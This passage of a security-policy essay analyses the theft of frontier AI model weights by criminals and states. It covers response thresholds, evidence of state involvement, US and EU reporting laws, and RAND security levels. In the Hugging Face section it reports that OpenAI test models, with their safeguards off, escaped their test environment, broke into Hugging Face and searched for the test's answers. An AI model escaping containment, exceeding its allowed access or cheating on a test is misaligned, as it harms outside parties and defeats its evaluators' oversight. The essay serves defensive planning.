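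After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a programme manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and denies that it did so because of these concerns.

### What the executives' reasoning left out

OpenAI's executives reasoned that because a private hacker had taken the information, no foreign government was involved and the breach therefore didn't threaten national security. This was a sensible first guess. Most intruders don't work for governments, this one hadn't taken any weights, and OpenAI could examine logs that outsiders couldn't. Reporting every intruder to the FBI would also waste both the company's time and the FBI's.

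But "no known ties" means little unless somebody has looked for ties. The FBI was best placed to look because it could ask informants and other agencies, while OpenAI could search its own systems. The executives chose not to consult the FBI because they believed the hacker had no ties, although nobody had tested that belief.

Design details are small and easy to pass on. Even if the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, he could have sold the data, or an intelligence service could have taken it from his computer. There is no public evidence that either of these things happened, but the executives' reasoning did not rule them out.

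### A rule for acting

A developer should act as if a state may have its data when:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that a state has the data, L is the loss that acting could prevent, and C is the cost of acting. If, for illustration, L is $1 billion and C is $5 million, the threshold for p is $5 million / $1 billion, or 0.5 percent.

That is a very low bar. In the earlier example of three governments watching criminal gangs, there was a 27 percent chance that at least one government would get stolen weights, even though the thieves were certainly ordinary criminals. A 2 percent chance that an intruder had copied the weights would therefore justify acting, because the chance that at least one government would get them would be 0.54 percent (0.02 × 0.27).

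L is easy to overestimate. It should include only what the developer can still prevent, such as a second theft by the same route, because a state that already has the weights will keep them whatever the developer does. The table shows how the threshold changes with L, both for a full response and for the much cheaper step of saving the evidence and telling the government.

| Loss that acting could prevent | Threshold for a full response ($5 million) | Threshold for saving evidence and telling the government ($100,000) |
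|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0.1% |
| $10 million | 50% | 1% |

OpenAI's 2023 breach probably belongs in the bottom row, since the hacker took discussions rather than weights. On these figures, a full response may not have been worth paying for, but the executives could still have been wrong not to call the FBI.

The loss also grows as models improve. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that it probably wouldn't be hugely harmful to society if someone else had the company's latest technology. That was a reasonable view of the models at the time. Two years later, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company by themselves, so a developer shouldn't rely on a 2024 figure for L.

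### Signs of a state's interest

Some evidence makes it more likely that a state was behind an intrusion, and some makes it more likely that a state will end up with the data. An intrusion may show one kind of evidence without the other. Both assessments are matters of judgment.

| Evidence | A state was behind it | A state will get the data | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder searched for weights or training methods | More likely | More likely | Moderate, and falling |
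| The intruder took research and left customer data | More likely | More likely | Moderate, if the customer data was within reach |
| No ransom demand | More likely | Slightly more likely | Poor in the first weeks, better after months |
| A ransom demand | Less likely | Possibly more likely | Moderate for the first question, poor for the second |
| The files appear for sale | Less likely | More likely | Good only if the files are genuine |

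What the intruder searched for is probably the best evidence of state collection, because a spy can't easily disguise it without giving up the files they came for. For example, iTnews reports that the China-linked group UNC6508 searched for defence intelligence as well as AI. That combination points to a government much more strongly than an interest in AI alone would.

An intruder's interest in AI, even the theft of a model, is by itself weaker evidence of state collection than it used to be. Infosecurity Magazine reports that both state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs increasingly went after proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. Their targets included government, military and healthcare organisations as well as AI companies.

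A company that finds strangers using its computing power could also mistake state hackers for criminals who want to use its chips for free. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects UNC6508 of running open-weight models inside hacked cloud accounts, where commercial AI providers can't monitor the group's prompts. The criminal explanation is still plausible in some cases, such as one in April 2026 when an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start powerful processors at a victim's expense.

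An intruder's choice to take research rather than customer data is useful evidence of motive only if the intruder could have taken both, which would not be the case if the customer records were on a separate network that the intruder never reached.

A week without an extortion demand is weak evidence of state collection, because extortion groups such as CL0P keep quiet until they have copied the data. A longer silence is more informative, but someone who breaks in only to resell the access may never contact the victim.

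If the thieves later offer the weights for sale, that suggests no state ordered the theft, but any state could then buy them. The developer should compare any sample with its own files before drawing conclusions, because the seller may have only old files or none at all.

The pace of an intrusion may also become less informative. One criminal group used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of logins in under six hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Google's chief threat analyst expects criminals to favour attacks that are too fast for defenders. That would make slow intrusions look more like espionage. But AI agents also make long campaigns cheaper, so criminals may run more of those too.

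A criminal stealing for a private buyer would take research, ignore customer data and send no ransom demand, all for the same reason. An investigator shouldn't treat these as three independent clues, because that would greatly overstate the case for state involvement.

### How Hugging Face's early guesses failed

An intruder broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July 2026 by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly concluded that AI agents had run the attack from start to finish. The company didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested it could be either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without restrictions.

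Both guesses were wrong. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker as unidentified on 20 July. OpenAI then announced that the attackers were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so it could test how well the models hacked. The models escaped from the test environment and searched Hugging Face's database for the test's answers.

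An investigator using the signs in the table might easily have wrongly suspected a government. The intruder went after internal datasets, used previously unknown flaws and produced decoy activity, and Hugging Face reported no ransom demand. Weighing the evidence more carefully wouldn't have helped much, because few investigators would have considered the real explanation, that an AI model was trying to cheat on a test.

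Hugging Face also couldn't have found the answer in its own logs. OpenAI's security team had noticed the unusual activity from its side, but OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face, according to a claim relayed in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026). A government agency that had heard from both companies early might have connected the two accounts sooner.

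A developer should need far less evidence to protect itself than to accuse anyone. Hugging Face responded well without knowing who was responsible. It replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and told the police. If it had publicly blamed a foreign government in its first disclosure, it would have had to retract the accusation within days.

### What acting involves

A developer should first preserve evidence, because repairs may destroy it. It should copy the affected disks before rebuilding any servers, and keep logs that it would normally delete after 90 days. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct an intrusion into its systems from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

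Commercial frontier models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. A frontier developer could use one of its own models if the investigators can run it on machines the intruder hasn't reached.

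The developer should tell the government privately and early, even if it isn't sure what the intruder took. An intelligence agency may recognise the tools, or may have heard somebody offering the files. Its report should separate what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects, so that officials don't treat suspicions as confirmed.

Replacing credentials means replacing every key and password the intruder could have reached, even those it isn't known to have used. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials first, then others as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

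Finally, the developer should assume that copies exist and that it won't recover them all. It can watch for its model in use elsewhere and warn customers if someone could use the weights to find ways to attack their systems. It should keep doing this even if the thief promises to delete the files or is arrested.

### The case against acting early

A threshold of 0.5 percent produces many false alarms. If a developer had 20 intrusions a year, each with exactly a 0.5 percent chance of giving a state its data, it would spend $100 million a year on full responses and meet one real case per decade on average. Over that decade it would spend $1 billion to prevent a $1 billion loss, which only breaks even. If the preventable loss were really $100 million, the developer would have wasted $900 million. Since nobody can measure p or L well, an executive could also choose figures that justify almost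 any decision.

Frequent alarms also do harm that the rule doesn't account for. Employees who have spent several weekends on false alarms will probably take the next one less seriously, and so will the FBI. Starting with the steps that take little effort reduces this problem. Hugging Face uses AI to sort its security alerts and now calls in a person within minutes when an alert looks severe, so its staff don't have to treat every oddity as an emergency.

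Fear of foreign spies could also slow research. A developer might close internal forums like the one the hacker read in 2023, although researchers use them to learn from each other. It might become suspicious of foreign employees, too. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and would have to work out how to handle the risks. American and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude people because of their nationality, and by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. These concerns are a good argument against permanent restrictions after a doubtful alarm, but a weak one against saving logs or calling the FBI.

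The rule could also cause needless diplomatic tension. Officials might treat a developer's 1 percent suspicion as an accusation, or leak it. A private report that gives the evidence and states the uncertainty is much less risky than a press release, and lets the government decide whether to blame anyone.

### What the law requires

American state laws on frontier AI would seldom require a developer to report a theft of weights that led to no further harm. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other kinds of incident involve a model deceiving its developer, or serious harm such as a catastrophe. If a foreign state copied the weights and used them for research,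 the developer would probably not have to report it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has the same injury condition. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its engrossed version, which predates the final act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the other two.

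| Law | When it covers stolen weights | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The theft causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery | Since January 2026 |
| New York | The theft causes death or injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | The theft causes death or injury | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred | From January 2027 |
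| EU | The theft counts as a serious incident | Without undue delay; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under a voluntary code | Since August 2025 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier version of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, set a broader duty. It covered theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt, so it could well have covered a theft by a hostile state.

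The EU comes closest to requiring a report. Under Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which a theft of weights would probably be. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* says that the Act's code of practice is voluntary and leaves the criteria for reporting unclear. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't clarify those criteria because, as Freshfields explains, it covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems.

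Fear of publicity or blame is a fairly weak reason not to report. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public records requests. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

None of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the 2023 breach, because the hacker took no weights and nobody was hurt. Executives facing a similar intrusion today would still have to decide whether to call the FBI, though other laws may apply, for example if the thief also takes personal data.

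## What each route means for developers' threat models

A developer has to plan most of its defences before it knows who the intruder will be. It starts from a threat model, a statement of which attackers it means to stop and which it accepts it probably can't. It usually chooses a level of attacker and builds defences to match. But if criminals can pass weights to a government, the developer also has to consider who might end up with the weights.

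### RAND's five security levels

Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to one of its five levels of attacker and includes everything the lower security levels require. The table lists some of the main requirements RAND set out in 2024.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, a second proof of identity at login |
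| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights kept encrypted and only on servers, logs of every sensitive action, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, a delay so that someone can review what leaves |
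| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Still stricter isolation, probably with a government's help |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for defending against criminals. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3 the developer assumes that the attacker already has something unexpected, such as an employee's access or an unknown software flaw. It therefore needs two independent layers of defence to keep a single failure from exposing the weights.

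SL3 is also fairly achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks it down into 262 specific controls against 31 methods of attack. The controls are designed so that a company could introduce them within 6 to 12 months.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) summarises the finding as insufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks. EconoTimes doesn't explain who carried out the reviews or which requirements the companies failed to meet. If the rating is right, a leading state could probably steal the weights with a standard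 operation, and the best criminal groups might have a chance too.

### Where developers draw the line

Developers' safety policies are much vaguer about attackers than RAND is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collects the descriptions of dangerous people and groups in 12 developers' policies as of April 2026. Most of these concern who might misuse a model rather than who might steal it.

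OpenAI's April 2025 policy mentions novices, experts, terrorists and "professional hackers", none of which is explicitly a state. Anthropic's April 2026 policy ranges from people with an undergraduate science degree to the strongest plausible actors "not bound by a credible governance regime", which could include both gangs and governments. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy refers to "well-resourced state actors" in its discussion of hacking, and to actors with low to medium resources in its discussion of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

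Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, was clearer. Its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that had state-level resources or backing and could develop new attacks. Grouping state-backed gangs with states is a reasonable judgment of their skill, but a developer can't tell in advance which gangs will have a state's backing when they attack.

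Google DeepMind argues in its policy that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as RAND's OC3 groups. This is probably true, but the argument works only if the thief is also the eventual user. If a capable gang stole the weights and published them, a small terrorist group would only need to rent servers to run the model.

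### The thief and the final holder

The defences a developer needs depend on the thief's capability, but the harm depends on who ends up with the weights. A government with chips and engineers can do far more with them than a gang that can't afford to run them, so a theft by a weak attacker can be as damaging as one by a strong attacker. If a lone criminal finds a forgotten copy on a badly protected server and sells it to an intelligence service, the harm is the same as if the service had spent $10 million on its own operation, even though SL2 defences might have stopped him.

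A developer's threat model should estimate separately what an attacker could do, including with any help a state might provide, and where the weights could go after a theft. The thief's identity and motive are only weak evidence about where the weights could go. The table gives both estimates for each of the three routes.

| Route | Attacker to plan for | Defences that matter more | What helps less than it seems to |
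|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | A gang with some of a state's tools, money or access | Protection against methods a state could lend, and against insiders | Judging a gang by its earlier attacks |
| Buying | Any gang or insider who expects to find a customer | SL3 for every copy of the weights, and watching criminal markets | Asking only whether a state would attack the company itself |
| Seizing | Any criminals whom an intelligence service might be watching | SL3 for every copy, and plans that assume copies have spread | Paying the thieves to delete the files |

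### Commissioning and borrowed tools

RAND places each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use the attack method it guards against. Eight of RAND's 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so the specific defences against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. A developer that stops at SL3 may have no defence designed to stop a criminal group that gets one of these methods from a state.

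Some methods are much easier for a state to share than others. A state can send a gang an unknown software flaw in a message, or tell it what a wiretap revealed, but it can't share the ability to seize a data centre by military force, which is also on RAND's list. For each method that criminals can't manage by themselves, the developer should ask whether a state could share it with them.

Software flaws that a state shares with a gang may be less of a problem at SL3 than they sound, since SL3 already assumes that attackers have some. It is harder to plan for an attack in which a state places an employee at the developer, which criminals can rarely do, and a gang does the hacking. SL3's defences against insiders would still help, because a planted employee has to get past the same access limits and approvals as a disgruntled one.

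A state could also help a gang choose whom to bribe. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* argues that state-linked hackers have spent more than a decade collecting Americans' personal data, including the clearance files of more than 20 million federal employees and the financial histories of about 145 million people. Combined, these records could show which of a company's employees are in debt. The article is a commentary and doesn't show that anyone has passed such data to a gang. But a list of ten indebted engineers would be small, possibly more useful than malware, and easy for the state to deny supplying. A developer can reduce this risk by offering help to employees with access to the weights if they get into financial trouble, and by ensuring that none of them can copy the files alone.

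AI tools may make gangs more capable than usual even without a state's help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute on a simulated network of a company doing sensitive research. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, started without a login and gained administrative control of the research systems in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 a run, while RAND budgets $1 million for an operation by a top criminal group.

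The test was easier than a real theft because nobody was watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems more directly than the testers had intended. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards, which a gang using the public version would first have to get around. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Still, a developer that placed gangs at OC3 in 2024 should recheck that placement whenever a more capable model comes out.

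### Buying and the price of a theft

Stopping criminals also stops any state that hoped to buy from them. Better defences reduce the chance that a theft succeeds, which raises the price a gang needs to make the attempt worthwhile. In the earlier example, a gang that started without access spent $1 million for a 5 percent chance of getting the weights and an 80 percent chance of then finding a customer, so it needed a price of $25 million. If the developer cut the chance of success to 1 percent, the gang would need:

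$1 million / (0.01 × 0.80) = $125 million

That is more than the $100 million assumed earlier as the value of having the only copy.

A gang that has reached the storage servers by luck is much harder to discourage. If it must spend a further $50,000 for a 30 percent chance of success, it needs a sale price of only about $210,000 to make the theft worthwhile. Even if the developer's internal defences cut that chance to 1 percent, the gang would need $6.25 million, less than a third of the highest price Operation Zero advertised for an exploit. Strong outer defences are therefore not enough to remove the incentive to steal for sale, and the developer also has to protect the weights from someone already inside its network.

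Watching criminal markets may reveal a theft, though it can't prevent one. Trenchant learned in 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its software, but Peter Williams kept selling for months afterwards. A developer that finds its weights for sale can close the route the thief used, warn its government and perhaps release its next model sooner. Selling a frontier model might take weeks, so the developer could do some of this before a buyer has the model running.

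Monitoring for stolen weights is mostly useful when it covers brokers and the people around them, because a careful seller wouldn't advertise on a public forum. Intelligence agencies are much better placed to do this than a private company, which can do little of it alone and might break the law by trying to buy back its own files. Before any theft, the developer could give the agencies a way to recognise its weights, such as fingerprints of the main files, so that they don't have to ask for one after finding an offer. A thief can defeat a simple fingerprint by changing a single number in the file, so the developer would also need a test based on how the model behaves.

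### Seizing and ransom payments

A ransom paid for deletion can affect only the copies that the gang still controls. Suppose, as before, that there is a 27 percent chance that at least one government has already taken the weights from the gang. Suppose also that if none has, there is a 40 percent chance that one will later buy or seize them. If the developer doesn't pay, the chance that a government gets the weights is:

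0.27 + 0.73 × 0.40 ≈ 56%

If the developer pays, the result depends on whether the gang keeps its promise.

| Chance that the gang deletes every copy | Chance that a government gets the weights |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 100% | 27% |

LockBit habitually kept data after victims had paid, which suggests that the upper rows are more realistic. The developer also can't check which row it is in, so it has to take the same precautions as if it hadn't paid.

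There is some case for paying. If keeping the weights from a government were worth $1 billion, reducing the chance that it gets them by six percentage points would be worth about $60 million, which might well exceed the ransom. A gang that has been paid may also delay publishing the weights. Publication would give them to every government at once, but after a few months a released model would have lost much of its lead. However, payment rewards the theft and gives other gangs that hear of it more reason to try. A developer should regard a ransom as buying, at most, a possible delay. Before it faces a deadline, it should decide whether it would ever pay.

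### Defences for every route

Some defences work regardless of who breaks in or where the weights would go. They all make it harder to get a complete copy out.

RAND says many other controls require keeping the weights in a few monitored places, because a company can't guard copies it has lost track of. Reducing the number of people with access also helps. In the earlier example, malware on 20 randomly chosen devices had a 29 percent chance of reaching at least one of the 50 employees who could copy the weights. If only ten employees could copy them, the chance would fall to about 6 percent.

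**Limits on outgoing data.** A running model reads its weights constantly but sends out only text, which is tiny by comparison. If a token takes about four bytes and a user receives 50 tokens a second, a server with 500 users at once needs to send:

500 × 50 × 4 = 100,000 bytes a second

With a hardware limit at that rate, a thief who controlled the server would need about 116 days to copy a one-terabyte model. An intruder would have almost no chance of staying undetected that long if the overall median dwell time of 14 days applied, but about an even chance if the espionage median of 122 days applied.

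The limit is much weaker for a popular model that runs on many servers. If each server holds all the weights, a thief who controls 100 of them can take a different part from each and finish in little more than a day. Compressing the weights would also shorten the theft. A state would most want unreleased models, and a tight limit is more practical for these because they may run on only a few servers for a few hundred researchers. Their weights still have to move between machines during training and testing, however, and the developer would have to protect those connections separately.

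An intruder with an administrator's rights can normally read whatever is in a server's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere which security projects mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to frontier developers, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for the two hardware projects than for the recommendations for more testing and auditing.

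**Suppliers.** RAND expects a developer at SL3 to keep a list of all the software it uses and to hold its suppliers to standards that match its own. TeamPCP's poisoned packages show why, because they infected devices at OpenAI through a tool that many other companies also used. A small data supplier like Mercor may not be able to afford SL3, so the developer may have to give it less sensitive material or pay for part of its security.

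None of this does much to protect training methods, which criminals can also sell to a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its methods if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. But a state with strong AI companies may well want the methods more, so a developer making this choice should be clear about which state it is defending against.

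### If states set the standard

A sceptic could argue that developers should plan for states and need not give criminals separate attention. The most capable states are the harder threat, and by RAND's definitions, each level of attacker can do everything that the levels below it can. On this view, a developer that can stop a leading intelligence service can also stop a gang, whether or not the gang has a customer.

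Leading developers seem to be moving that way. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence. It cites the head of the security company Strider, who says that foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important project.

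How much criminals add depends on who else is trying to steal the weights. Let s be the chance in a given year that a state's own team steals them, c the chance that criminals do, and h the chance that a state then gets the criminals' copy. If the two kinds of theft are independent, the chance that a state ends up with the weights is:

1 − (1 − s) × (1 − c × h)

The table assumes that h is 40 percent. All the figures are invented.

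| Developer | State's own team succeeds | Criminals succeed | A state ends up with the weights | Points added by criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading, below SL3 | 30% | 10% | 32.8% | 2.8 |
| Leading, at SL3 | 20% | 1% | 20.3% | 0.3 |
| Leading, at SL4 | 2% | 0.1% | 2.04% | 0.04 |
| Smaller, below SL3, with little direct interest from states | 1% | 10% | 5.0% | 4.0 |

The sceptic is right about the first three rows, where a state's own operators account for most of the danger. A leading developer would make a serious mistake if it concentrated on criminals and neglected states. If a leading developer has reached SL4, the threat from criminals hardly changes its plan.

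The last row, by contrast, describes a smaller company that might have one unusually good model, perhaps for finding software flaws, that no intelligence service has noticed or thinks worth a whole operation. Criminals who attack thousands of companies at once could come across the model, and a state could then buy or seize it from them. For this company, criminals account for four-fifths of the risk. Defences that reduced the criminals' chance of success to 1 percent would cut the total risk from 5 percent to about 1.4 percent, even if they did nothing to stop states.

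A leading developer still working towards SL4 also has reasons to care about criminals. Isolating storage and replacing hardware may take years, whereas RAND designed the SL3 controls to be introduced within a year. These controls are also part of SL4, so the developer loses nothing by finishing them first. Until it does, states whose own hackers couldn't steal the weights might get them from a capable gang.

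Stronger deterrence could also make criminals more important. If the American government convinced other governments that it would severely punish direct theft, some might decide not to send their own operators. But the threat of punishment would do less to stop an intelligence service from copying weights that a gang had already stolen, because the service would leave no trace on the developer's network and the gang might never notice.
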